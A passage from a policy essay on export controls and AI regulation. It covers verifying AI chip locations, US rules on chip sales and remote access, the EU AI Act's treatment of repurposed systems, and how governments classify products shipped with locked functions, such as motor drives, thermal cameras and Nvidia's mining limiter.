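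The lock responds only to movement, so a factory can switch from pump housings to missile parts without triggering it, as long as the machine stays in place. Moving the machine ten metres to make room for a conveyor belt may trigger the lock, and the factory may then have to wait for the maker to unlock it.

### Locating AI chips

AI chips are easier to smuggle than large machine tools, and several firms may handle them before they reach a user. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview about research at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites one estimate that over 450,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The estimate is uncertain because it is based on smuggling that investigators have detected.

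The Georgetown researchers compared physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and several ways to locate a chip electronically. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings did, though the researchers said pings also have serious limitations.

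In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. The chip signs its reply with a secret key so that another machine can't answer for it. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending the message, the chip is at most 1,500 km away and can't be in Shenzhen. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but not closer. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report by the US policy institute IAPS, found that software alone could probably do this check at fairly low cost.

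The Chip Security Act would make some form of checking compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on covered chips sent abroad, which could be software, hardware or "periodic" audits at the buyer's site. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, because otherwise a buyer can move incriminating items beforehand. In an amendment to the annual defence bill, Huizenga (2026), the act's sponsor, asked for a study of ways to detect whether anyone had illegally "diverted or accessed" a chip, which would cover more than the chip's location.

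The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia's representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 3 December 2026, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to add the act to the defence bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The act had not become law by the following day.

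On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software verifies the location and identity of products and already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Nvidia will also continue to visit customers after delivery.

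All of these systems detect a chip in the wrong place. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore might serve an American company's regional customers or belong to a training cluster under an intermediary with ties to China. The article also says that tracking at scale is not feasible, but Nvidia's private comments and its new requirement make that claim hard to defend.

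### The January 2026 rule on chips for China

BIS tried to control users as well as places when it relaxed its policy on chip sales to China and Macau. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), applications to export Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, the exporter must certify several things:

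- The chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons uses, and no forbidden party will get remote access to them.
- The buyer has procedures for screening its customers, and the exporter has described them to BIS.
- BIS has a list of intended remote users who are in China or any of seven other places, or whose parent companies are based there.
- The total computing power of the chips sent to China and Macau is no more than half of what American customers have received in the same product.
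- An independent laboratory in the United States will test every shipment before export, though it may test a sample from each batch.

The laboratory measures figures such as processing performance and memory bandwidth to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states. These tests do not show what a buyer will run, so the rule relies on the buyer's screening and the list of remote users for that. A November 2026 rule on data centres in other countries also covers remote access.

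The January rule also contains something close to an end-use certificate for model weights. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that the buyer or its customers "will not transfer model weights trained on the AI commodities" to undisclosed users or without BIS's permission. The exporter may verify this through the buyer, which could mean just asking. BIS says it will routinely check relevant parts of the certifications by any method it thinks appropriate, but doesn't explain how it would detect that someone had copied the weights. Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200 chips by December 2026, so the promise may cover few buyers.

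### Does monitoring need an object to visit?

The supercomputer checks suggest that monitoring depends on having a physical object to count and visit. Commerce had a list of 390 computers, each of which could be in only one place at a time. Model weights can be copied while the original stays in place, so an inspector who finds the licensed file on the right server still doesn't know whether other copies exist.

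Regulators can't visit model weights, which makes it harder to check where the weights are than how they are used. Visits were never a good way to find out what a computer was doing, so regulators lose less than it might seem.

Weights also need chips to run. A very large model needs a data centre, which inspectors can find and visit. The robots' onboard model is small enough to run on many ordinary machines, so counting chips would do little to control it. Even in a data centre, inspectors can't tell AI training from a climate simulation by electricity use alone, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). Software that also looked at network traffic and chip activity identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to disguise their work.

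A certificate for the robots' weights could contain promises like these:

| Promise | Possible check | What the check would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Run the weights only on the 200 robots | Signed reports from the robots | A copy on any other machine |
| Do not pass the weights on | A hidden mark unique to each buyer's copy | Copies nobody finds, or from which someone has removed the mark |
| Do not retrain the model | Signed reports, because retraining changes the file | Retraining of a copy elsewhere |
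| Use the model only for warehouse work | Logs of instructions and movements | Logs the owner edits or switches off |
| Delete the weights when the contract ends | An inspection of the owner's machines | A backup the owner does not show |

The signed reports would use attestation, in which a protected part of the chip computes a short fingerprint of the machine's software and weights and signs it with a secret key. The maker compares this fingerprint with that of the version it sold. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, so the maker would know that the owner had retrained the model, but not whether the robots had learned to follow people or to lift a new kind of box. An adapter can change the model's behavior without altering the original file, so the report would have to cover adapters and instruction files too.

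Logs can show more about use. Ansari notes that cloud companies already record chip type, hours of use and network traffic for billing, and rates this method as ready to deploy. But each company sees only its own machines, and a customer turned away by one provider can split the work among several others. Billing records also don't show what the customer used the computing for. A log of the robots' instructions and movements would be much better evidence, but the owner controls the robots and can switch the log off.

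If the maker keeps the weights on its own servers, the owner has no file to copy, and the maker can keep the logs and cut off a customer. The maker sees every request, whereas the inspectors of the 1990s saw a computer once. Hosting the model this way is probably the best substitute for a visit, but the maker still has to recognise misuse, and an instruction to follow the person in the red jacket could come from a warehouse manager or a military unit. Hosting also exposes the customer's camera images to the maker and leaves the robots without the model when the connection fails.

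Encryption can tie a model's weights to a physical object without the maker having to host them. The maker could send an encrypted file that only a particular chip can unlock, and only after attestation shows that the chip is running approved software. A copied file would be useless on other hardware, so inspectors could go back to counting chips. The method fails if anyone extracts the key or the unlocked weights from a single chip, and it can't protect a model whose weights are already public.

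## When a change of use counts as a new act, and who answers for it

Governments can also treat a change of use as a regulated act in itself. US export law does this with in-country transfers, some of which need a licence even though the goods never leave the country. The European Union's AI Act, a product-safety law, can instead turn a customer who repurposes an AI system into its legal provider, with most of the duties of the company that built it.

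### A new use within one country

BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016) defines an in-country transfer as any change in an item's use or user within one foreign country. The only exception is for software and technology passed between American citizens, companies and other "U.S. persons." A brewery that sells its American pumps to a uranium plant in the same foreign country has made an in-country transfer. On a plain reading, the brewery has also made one if it keeps the pumps and starts processing uranium with them.

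An in-country transfer needs a licence only if some other rule requires one, usually a catch-all clause or a condition in the original licence. For an EAR99 product such as the warehouse robots, most changes of use have no legal effect. A buyer who switches the robots from moving boxes to moving furniture has changed their end use, but no rule forbids it. If the buyer switches them to moving chemical shells, the weapons clause applies and the buyer needs a licence.

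The clause on nuclear uses did not always cover such changes. It applied only to exports and reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) until BIS's *Conforming Changes to Certain End-User/End-Use Based Controls in the EAR* (2008) added in-country transfers. The clauses on missiles and on chemical and biological weapons already covered those transfers.

The EAR still apply to goods after export, so whoever makes a later transfer must apply for any licence required, even if they have never dealt with an American company. The original seller is not responsible for a later change that it neither knew about at the time of sale nor helped bring about. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million.

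It is less certain that an owner can make an in-country transfer alone. The definition doesn't mention a second person, but BIS guidance on reexports describes an in-country transfer as a shipment, transmission or release "from one person to another person". Under this narrower description, a depot that retrains its own robots has transferred nothing. The regulation's wording treats a change of end use as enough for a transfer, and the regulation should prevail over the guidance, but a defence lawyer would certainly quote the guidance.

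### Arms exports and European dual-use law

American rules on arms exports are stricter. A foreign buyer needs written approval from the State Department before putting a defence article to any use not stated on the export licence, even a harmless one. An air force that bought a radar to guard an airfield would need that approval before using it to study bird migration. Under the Commerce Department's rules, the new use would matter only if it was forbidden or broke a licence condition.

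The two sets of rules come from different statutes and agencies. The Federal Register (2016) notice that set the current definition of in-country transfer says the rules "often use different words, or the same words differently" for similar aims.

The Arms Export Control Act requires countries that buy weapons directly from the US government to agree not to change the weapons' use without the president's consent. In 1982 the Reagan administration suspended deliveries of cluster munitions to Israel after Israel used them in Lebanon. The suspension lasted six years but did not affect the munitions Israel already held.

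EU dual-use law has no equivalent of the in-country transfer. Regulation 2021/821 covers exports, brokering, transit and technical assistance, but it does not treat a new use in the buyer's country as a new act once the goods have arrived. National authorities rely mainly on the conditions they can attach to a licence beforehand and the end-use statement they normally require for an individual licence. If the buyer breaks its promise, the authority can revoke whatever remains of the licence. The robots needed no licence, so a European authority would have no conditions to enforce.

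Since March 2024, EU sanctions on Russia have also required sellers of certain sensitive goods to include a contract clause that bans re-export to Russia, with adequate remedies for a breach. An exporter that learns of a breach must tell its national authority. The foreign buyer answers to the seller under the contract, so the EU doesn't have to claim authority over a company abroad. The clause restricts only where the goods go, but a similar one could forbid certain uses.

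### The November 2026 control on data centres

On 19 November 2026 the United States applied the idea of changed use to AI chips. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added a control to the EAR (§ 744.24) on chips in data centres that rent computing power to certain foreign companies, and removed the entry for model weights. According to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

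The United States already restricted exports of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in another country. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that supplied Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. US authorities also suspect it of diverting chips to China.

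Under § 744.24, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre outside the United States that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places, such as a French subsidiary of a Chinese company. BIS reviews licence applications case by case.

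The American law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that knowledge matters at the time of each transaction. Suppose an exporter sells 2,000 chips to a Norwegian data centre that serves only European customers. The exporter has no reason to expect any others, so § 744.24 does not require a licence. Six months later, the data centre agrees to rent 800 of the chips to the French subsidiary. This changes their use from permitted to prohibited, and the data centre must get a licence before providing the service.

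In such a case, BIS puts the duty on the data centre's owner, its operator or another party making the transfer. That settles much of the doubt about an owner who acts alone, at least for these chips. The duty also applies to a holder who had no part in the original sale. If the Norwegian company goes bankrupt and a Swedish one buys the building and chips, the Swedish company needs a licence to take on the same customer.

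Putting the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't remove the control. A foreign product normally falls outside the EAR if controlled American content makes up a small enough share of its value. Morrison Foerster notes that companies can't use this allowance if anyone in the supply chain knows of a prohibited use.

### How much computing power is significant

The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP combines a chip's speed with the number of bits in each number it processes, which makes chips that work at different levels of precision comparable. The formula counts multiply-and-add operations in trillions per second:

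TPP = 2 × multiply-and-add operations × bits per number

Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion such operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or about 15,832. The threshold of 12,000,000 is equivalent to 757.96 H100s, so a data centre can provide at most 757 of them, or about 95 standard eight-chip servers, to Chinese customers without a licence under § 744.24. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 of them exceed the threshold.

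A cluster of 758 H100s is small by the standards of leading AI companies. At 40% of peak speed on 16-bit numbers, it would take about a year to perform 10^25 operations, and more than ten years to reach the 10^26 in the former control on model weights. It could fine-tune a model or run one for many users much sooner. BIS says it wants to prevent both the training and the running of advanced models, which may explain why it set the threshold so low.

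The threshold also covers linked data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose an operator rents 500 H100s to Chinese customers at each of two sites. Each site provides about 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold if the sites run separately. If they are linked, the total is about 15.8 million and the operator needs a licence.

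The American supercomputer thresholds of the 1990s applied to single machines, so buyers could avoid them by linking smaller computers. Counting linked sites together solves that problem within one company. But a customer could still rent 500 chips from each of three unrelated operators, and those sites would be counted together only if the connections the customer set up between them made them linked. Training one model across distant sites is slower and harder than training it in one place, but a customer that only wants to run a finished model can split the work quite easily.

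The control depends mainly on who the customer is and how much computing power it gets, which an operator can find in its contracts and billing records. The only part that depends on use is the exception for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops use to suggest products. A customer could rent 2,000 chips for a recommender system and later use them to train a language model. The customer, the chips and the bill would be the same, so the operator might not notice that the exception no longer applied.

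### Services that began before the rule

Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies had 90 days to obtain a licence to continue. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) gives the deadline as 17 February 2027. BIS says an operator that misses it will "face future export restrictions".

That wording threatens an operator's next purchases but does not declare the existing service illegal. The definition of an in-country transfer may explain the choice. An operator that has served the same Chinese customer since 2025 has not changed the chips' end use since the rule took effect, so it is hard to identify a new transfer. The threat could still be effective, because a data centre that can't buy newer chips will soon lose customers.

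Lawyers also disagree with BIS about whether such arrangements were legal. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about earlier deployments that Chinese companies used remotely. If those deployments needed licences, companies could be penalised for sales they had thought lawful.

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the company takes delivery elsewhere. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (Wise, Leonard and Young, 2026) reports that BIS confirmed this on 31 May 2026, after a year of confusion over which rules it was enforcing. The requirement therefore covers a Chinese company's own data centre in Malaysia. The harder case is a Malaysian company that takes delivery of the chips and rents them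 to a Chinese one.

BIS calls its new control "a logical extension of existing controls", and describes the existing controls as covering chips "for" entities with headquarters in China. Much seems to depend on the word "for". If the Malaysian company bought the chips to fill an order from a single Chinese customer, BIS could argue that they had always been "for" that customer.

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by Wiley, another American law firm, disagrees. It says that US export controls did not previously bar data centres from giving remote access to customers in restricted countries, and cites BIS opinions from 2009 and 2014. The May 2026 guidance also said that, until further notice, genuine data centre operators did not have to stop using their chips if their activities were consistent with the EAR. Wiley has the better argument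 for ordinary rentals, because an existing ban would have left little need for § 744.24. The argument is weaker where a company bought chips for one Chinese customer and never planned to serve anyone else.

The rule has already affected business. In the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say investors and suppliers are pulling back from anything related to China. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis, a research firm, has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. SemiAnalysis also thinks Chinese laboratories may train models at home and run them abroad, which would still need a licence above the threshold.

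### The EU AI Act and changed purpose

The AI Act regulates AI systems in the EU market. Most of its duties fall on the "provider", which is usually the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. An organisation that uses the system in its work is a "deployer" and has fewer duties. The heaviest duties concern high-risk systems, including many that affect people's jobs, education or treatment by the police. Before selling such a system, the provider must manage its risks, document how it works, make human oversight possible and complete a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements.

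Under Article 25, a deployer, distributor or other third party becomes the provider of a system that someone else built if it changes the system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. For example, an employer that buys a general chatbot and sets it up to rank job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk recruitment system. A company also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, or makes a "substantial modification" to one that stays high-risk.

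Under the AI Act, a system's intended purpose is whatever the original provider said it was for in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. A regulator can compare those documents with what the customer is doing. A customer that gives the system a new purpose takes on responsibility for it. The American test of whether an item is "specially designed" also uses the developer's documents, but a customer's later conduct does not affect the result.

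A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. If a robot maker's assessment covers a robot that keeps learning the layout of its warehouse, that learning is not a substantial modification. The maker could also cover a function for following workers with a cart, which customers could later switch on without becoming providers.

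Once a customer becomes the provider, the original company is no longer the provider of that particular system. It must still give the new provider information and reasonable technical help, unless it clearly stated that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. This arrangement is sensible when both companies cooperate, but the original company can easily avoid the duty to help, since one sentence in the manual may be enough.

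EU machinery law will have a similar rule for the robots themselves from 20 January 2027. Regulation 2023/1230 will treat a company that substantially modifies a machine, physically or digitally, as its manufacturer. A modification is substantial if the original manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and it requires significant new protective measures. A software change that makes an arm move faster near people could qualify, but one that makes a robot better at watching people probably would not, because the regulation is mainly about physical safety.

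### The one-third guideline

The AI Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that the Act defines these models partly by their "significant generality" and their ability to perform many distinct tasks. Almost everyone who builds on such a model changes it somehow, so the European Commission had to decide which changes make someone a provider.

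In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission set an indicative threshold of one third of the compute, or number of operations, used to train the original model. A company that uses more than that to modify the model becomes the provider of the modified model, but its duties cover only the modification. If the company doesn't know the original figure, the threshold is one third of 10^25 operations for a model that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, and one third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model.

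Hardly any fine-tuning comes close to the threshold. Suppose the robots' onboard model has 7 billion weights, and its developer trained it on 4 trillion tokens, the small pieces into which a model divides its data. A common estimate is six operations per weight for each token, so the training took about 1.7 × 10^23 operations. The threshold is one third of that, or about 5.6 × 10^22. If the owner fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens of footage of people walking, the fine-tuning takes about 4.2 × 10^18 operations, roughly 1/13,000 of the threshold.

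The guideline spares small developers paperwork, but it is a poor indicator of whether a model has a new use. A company that used a lot of compute to teach a model Icelandic could become a provider, while one that used little to teach it to follow people would not. Wang and colleagues argue that technical measures such as compute are often poor proxies for harm and that regulation should focus on uses and their effects. They add that a base model's developer may not know how or why others will fine-tune it.

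Article 25 partly fills this gap, because it applies to a change of purpose no matter how much computing power the change takes. The owner of the robots could therefore become the provider of a high-risk system without becoming the provider of its model.

### Dates and exclusions

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The duties on most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The Parliament and the Council both supported a delay in early 2026, so an owner who turned a system into a high-risk one in December 2026 would probably not have to meet the high-risk duties yet.

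The AI Act doesn't apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion holds whether the user is a soldier or a contractor, and whether or not anyone has modified the system. A civilian robot therefore leaves the Act's scope when an army starts using it only for military work, which is also when an export control official would become concerned. The Act applies to the police unless their work is a matter of national security.

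It also covers only systems sold or used in the EU, and some foreign systems whose output people use there. It doesn't cover a system that moves boxes within a warehouse on another continent.

### The robots under both laws

The table assumes that the robots are American-made EAR99 goods and that the AI Act's high-risk duties already apply.

| What happens to the robots | US export law | EU AI Act |
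|---|---|---|
| A logistics company in China lends them to an army reconnaissance unit | The end user has changed, and the company needs a licence | Does not apply |
| A military depot reprograms its own robots to stack chemical shells | The depot needs a licence, if an owner can make a transfer alone | Does not apply, even inside the EU |
| A logistics company in Poland retrains them to monitor its staff | The end use has changed, but no licence is needed | The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system |
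| Polish police use them to identify passers-by from live video | No licence is needed | Banned in public places, with narrow exceptions |

The two laws overlap very little. American law specifies military and weapons uses and can apply anywhere in the world, while the AI Act mostly covers civilian uses inside the EU. Some uses fall under neither law. If an ordinary infantry unit in a country that is not under embargo retrains the robots to follow people, it needs no American licence and the AI Act does not apply.

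The Polish company is the easiest of these owners to hold responsible. It has premises, staff and customers in the EU, and an inspector can visit the warehouse and compare the robots' work with the maker's manual. A company that breaches a provider's duties can be fined up to EUR 15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller firms, the maximum is the lower of the two.

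The chemical weapons depot is the hardest case, because it will ignore any licence requirement and outsiders may never learn that the robots' use has changed. The requirement doesn't stop the robots, but it gives the United States a legal basis for punishing the depot's suppliers and for arresting anyone responsible who later travels to a country that will extradite them.

Foreign data centres are also outside the United States but are much easier to influence. They keep records of their customers, many have lenders who worry about sanctions, and nearly all want to buy more American chips. BIS also says it may act against countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them or requiring more licences for chips. An owner that has 200 working robots and its own programmers doesn't depend on the United States in the same way.

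A government that can't reach the owner might hold the maker responsible for whatever its customers do with its robots. The maker is easy to find and may be able to design robots that are harder to misuse. But it can't foresee every use of a general-purpose machine, and in the depot's case it took no part in the change. Strict liability would probably lead makers to sell only robots that owners can't retrain, which would also hurt a warehouse that wants to teach its robots to handle a new kind of box.

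American law is narrower. The last of the EAR's ten general prohibitions bars anyone from servicing, selling or forwarding an item if they know that someone has violated the regulations in connection with it. A maker that learns that a Chinese company has lent its robots to a reconnaissance unit without a licence is not responsible for the loan, but it commits its own violation if it then repairs the robots.

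## Functions shipped locked and unlocked later

A depot that can reprogram its own robots has little reason to apply to anyone for a licence. It would be in a weaker position if the robots already contained the function it wanted but only the maker could unlock it. Many products work like this. The manufacturer builds one design and sells it in a limited version and a more expensive full version, with only a key or a firmware file to separate them. (Firmware is the built-in software that runs a device's hardware.)

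Such products are hard to classify. Officials can classify them by what they do as sold or by what they could do once unlocked. The first method spares ordinary buyers the paperwork, but allows the export of hardware that a short code may turn into a controlled item. The second prevents this, but a drive for a water pump may then need the same licence as one for a uranium plant, and manufacturers gain nothing by fitting a lock. Governments use both methods, depending on the product.

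### Classifying an item by its maximum capability

The UK government takes the stricter approach to high-speed scientific cameras. Officials must judge modular cameras "by their maximum capability, using plug-ins available according to the camera manufacturer's specifications". One entry on the control list covers electronic framing cameras that take more than a million images a second. A modular camera that reaches that speed only with a plug-in from the maker's catalogue therefore falls under the entry, even if the buyer doesn't order the plug-in. The list also covers the plug-ins themselves.

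The UK treats AI chips similarly. It controls chips with a total processing performance of 6,000 or more. It calculates this figure from the "maximum value theoretically possible", which it assumes to be the highest speed in the manufacturer's manual or brochure, so running a chip at half speed doesn't change its classification.

Both tests are practical because the manufacturer has already worked out the maximum. An official can find the plug-ins in a catalogue and the chip's speed in a brochure.

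### Encryption that needs a key

Entry 5A002.a covers many products that use strong encryption to keep data confidential. A manufacturer may ship a router, for example, with its encryption switched off until the customer pays for a licence key. A technical note to the entry excludes dormant encryption that "can only be activated or enabled by means of secure 'cryptographic activation'".

Cryptographic activation means switching on encryption through a mechanism that the manufacturer provides and ties to a single unit or customer. The list gives licence keys based on serial numbers and digitally signed certificates as examples. If the mechanism weren't tied this way, one password could unlock every router, and any customer could publish it.

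The encryption control covers the key that unlocks the router, but not the router while it is locked. Entry 5A002.b covers a "cryptographic activation token", an item "designed or modified" to turn an unlisted product into a listed one by this method, or to add listed encryption functions to a product already on the list. Entries 5D002.b and 5E002.b extend this to tokens in the form of software or technology. A manufacturer could therefore ship 500 locked routers without an encryption licence but later need one to email the customer a one-line key.

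The token entries let the government decide again just before the function becomes available. Unlike a catch-all clause, they apply even if the exporter knows nothing about the buyer's plans and the government has sent no notice.

American rules work similarly. According to BIS's *Cryptographic Activation*, entry 5A002.a does not cover a product until someone activates its encryption, but if the activation mechanism is not secure, the entry covers the product from the start. The exemption used to be a separate note to the entry. A rule that followed Wassenaar's 2016 changes moved it into the main text, and BIS says the move did not change which products it exempts.

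Under the UK list, a manufacturer that ships a product with its encryption locked must give the authorities details on request, so that they can check whether a customer could use the encryption without secure activation.

### Motor drives and uranium enrichment

A frequency changer, often sold as a variable speed drive, converts mains electricity at 50 or 60 Hz into the frequency a motor needs. The simplest alternating-current motor turns about once per cycle, so at 600 Hz it makes about 36,000 revolutions a minute. Some machine-tool spindles run that fast, and so do the gas centrifuges that enrich uranium.

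Entry 3A225 covers drives that supply at least 40 volt-amperes at 600 Hz or more and hold the frequency to better than 0.2%. The power threshold is lower than the output of many laptop chargers, so it excludes very few drives. According to the trade publication Motion Control Tips, the EU amended its rules on these drives in December 2014.

The electronics in an ordinary industrial drive may be able to exceed 600 Hz, though few customers need that. The entry therefore exempts a drive if its hardware, software or technology limits it to less than the controlled performance, provided that removing the limit would require one of the following:

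- returning the drive to the original manufacturer;
- software that falls under entry 3D225, which covers programs "specially designed to enhance or release the performance" of a drive to the controlled level;
- a key that falls under entry 3E225, which covers technology "in the form of codes or keys" for the same purpose.

The United States puts the software and the keys in a single entry, 3D202, which Base's *ECCN 3D202* reproduces.

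Manufacturers have adapted to the threshold in different ways. Kollmorgen's *Dual Use Changes* announced that the company would cap all future products at 599 Hz, which takes them out of the entry. Beckhoff makes its AX5000 drive in controlled and uncontrolled versions. Beckhoff's *Dual Use* explains that one digit in the type code tells them apart, and that the entry covers early units with serial numbers below 68,000. Owners of these early units can ask Beckhoff's service department for a "downgrade", which could help a factory sell a used machine abroad.

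Lenze, another drive maker, had to stop owners from removing the limit by loading different firmware. It sells an older form of its i700 drive, with firmware versions beginning with V01, and a limited form, with versions beginning with V02. According to Lenze's *Dual-use regulation*, users can load only firmware with the same main version number, so they cannot load V01 firmware onto a V02 drive. Customers who need high speeds can still order customised i700, i750 and i950 drives, but Lenze's *EC dual-use regulation* lists these as needing export authorisation.

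The rules on drives are broader than those on encryption in that entry 3D225 covers an unlocking program no matter who wrote it, while cryptographic activation covers only the manufacturer's own mechanism. But the exemption for drives does not require the lock to be secure. If somebody published a free program that unlocked a popular drive, the drive would still "require" software of the listed kind, so on a literal reading it would keep its exemption. The program might be uncontrolled too, because export rules generally exempt software in the public domain.

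### Thermal cameras that must resist their owners

Thermal cameras form an image from heat, which makes them useful to electricians, firefighters and soldiers. Entry 6A003.b.4 controls many of them but exempts several kinds. One exemption covers cameras with certain types of sensor and a "maximum frame rate" of 9 Hz or less. A car travelling at 50 km/h moves about 1.5 metres between images at 9 Hz, compared with about 23 centimetres at 60 Hz. A slow camera can show a gap in a wall's insulation but is much less useful for aiming at a moving target.

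Other exemptions depend on how hard it is for the owner to change the camera. One covers certain cameras with limited detail and a fixed lens. If such a camera produces a viewable image, it must serve a single kind of application and be "designed not to be user modified". Another covers cameras that help people drive, provided they work only in their intended vehicle or an authorised test facility and contain an "active mechanism that forces the camera not to function" if it is removed from that vehicle.

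For another group of cameras, the exemption requires a part that limits the camera's response to infrared light. The manufacturer must design this part "not to be removed or modified", and the camera must stop working if someone removes it.

None of these exemptions comes with an entry for keys, because the owner is never supposed to unlock the camera. Governments apply the same idea to guns. The UK military list excludes firearms deactivated to official standards, and the European standards are meant to make them "irreversibly inoperable".

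These phrases set different standards. The camera entries do not specify how much time, skill or money an owner should need to defeat the lock. "Designed not to be user modified" may describe the manufacturer's intention better than the strength of the lock.

### The FLIR E4 camera

In 2013 the American company FLIR sold a range of handheld thermal cameras for finding electrical faults, damp and missing insulation. Vision Systems Design's *FLIR Systems releases seven new E Series thermal imaging cameras* lists a resolution of 80 × 60 pixels for the cheapest model, the E4, and 320 × 240 for the E8, which is 16 times as many pixels.

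Hackaday (2013) reported on 4 November that FLIR's $1,000 E4 thermal imaging camera contained the same circuits as the $6,000 E8, and that an enthusiast had unlocked the E8's higher resolution on the E4 by modifying the firmware. According to the forum thread *FLIR E4 thermal imaging camera teardown*, both cameras had the same 320 × 240 sensor, which could take 60 images a second.

The modification threatened FLIR's prices more than export controls, because FLIR sold both the E4 and the E8 with a frame rate of 9 Hz, and the present exemption for slow cameras sets no limit on pixels. But a government that had relied on the resolution limit would have found that every E4 already abroad could be turned into an E8.

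One part of the present entry relies on a figure that unlocking the E4 would not have changed. A camera qualifies as having limited detail only if each detector element covers an angle of at least 2 milliradians, which is 2 metres at a distance of a kilometre. Officials calculate this angle by dividing the field of view by the number of detector elements, regardless of the final image's size. The E4 and the E8 both had a 45° horizontal field of view and 320 elements across, so each comes to about 2.5 milliradians.

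The frame-rate exemption is less clear because it doesn't specify whether the "maximum" is the rate the firmware allows or the rate the sensor could reach. For the E4, these were 9 and 60 images a second.

### Nvidia's mining limit

Nvidia's lock on its RTX 3060 graphics card was also a commercial measure, because cryptocurrency miners were buying cards that Nvidia wanted to sell to gamers. Wuebbling (2021) announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* on 18 February 2021 that the card would mine at about half speed. Wuebbling also acknowledged that Nvidia's chips are programmable and that users constantly find new applications for them, including robotics.

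The FLIR limit applied to every image, but Nvidia's limit had to apply only to cryptocurrency mining. According to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA RTX 3060 Hashrate Limiter Defeated* (2021), the card detected calculations typical of mining and slowed the chip down. *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* reports that Nvidia said on 19 February that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the firmware prevented anyone from removing the limit.

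The card went on sale on 25 February. On 15 March, TechPowerUp reported that Nvidia's own driver 470.05 had disabled the limit. Notebookcheck put the mining speed at 25 million hashes (trial calculations) a second with the limit and 45 to 50 million without it.

Nvidia admitted that a driver for developers "inadvertently included code used for internal development" that removed the mining limit in some configurations, so nobody had needed to break the handshake. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but Notebookcheck found that people could still download it. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* called the episode a prime example of software security being only as strong as its weakest link.

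Nvidia still went on to halve the mining speed of newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, according to Windows Central's *NVIDIA halves hash rate of RTX 3080, 3070, 3060 Ti*. But it could not recover the copies of the driver that people already had.

### When a lock is good enough

These cases suggest that, in general, a government can reasonably classify an item by what it can do when sold if the government controls the key or requires a lock that resists the owner's attempts to open it. If neither is possible, the government should classify the item by what it could do once unlocked.

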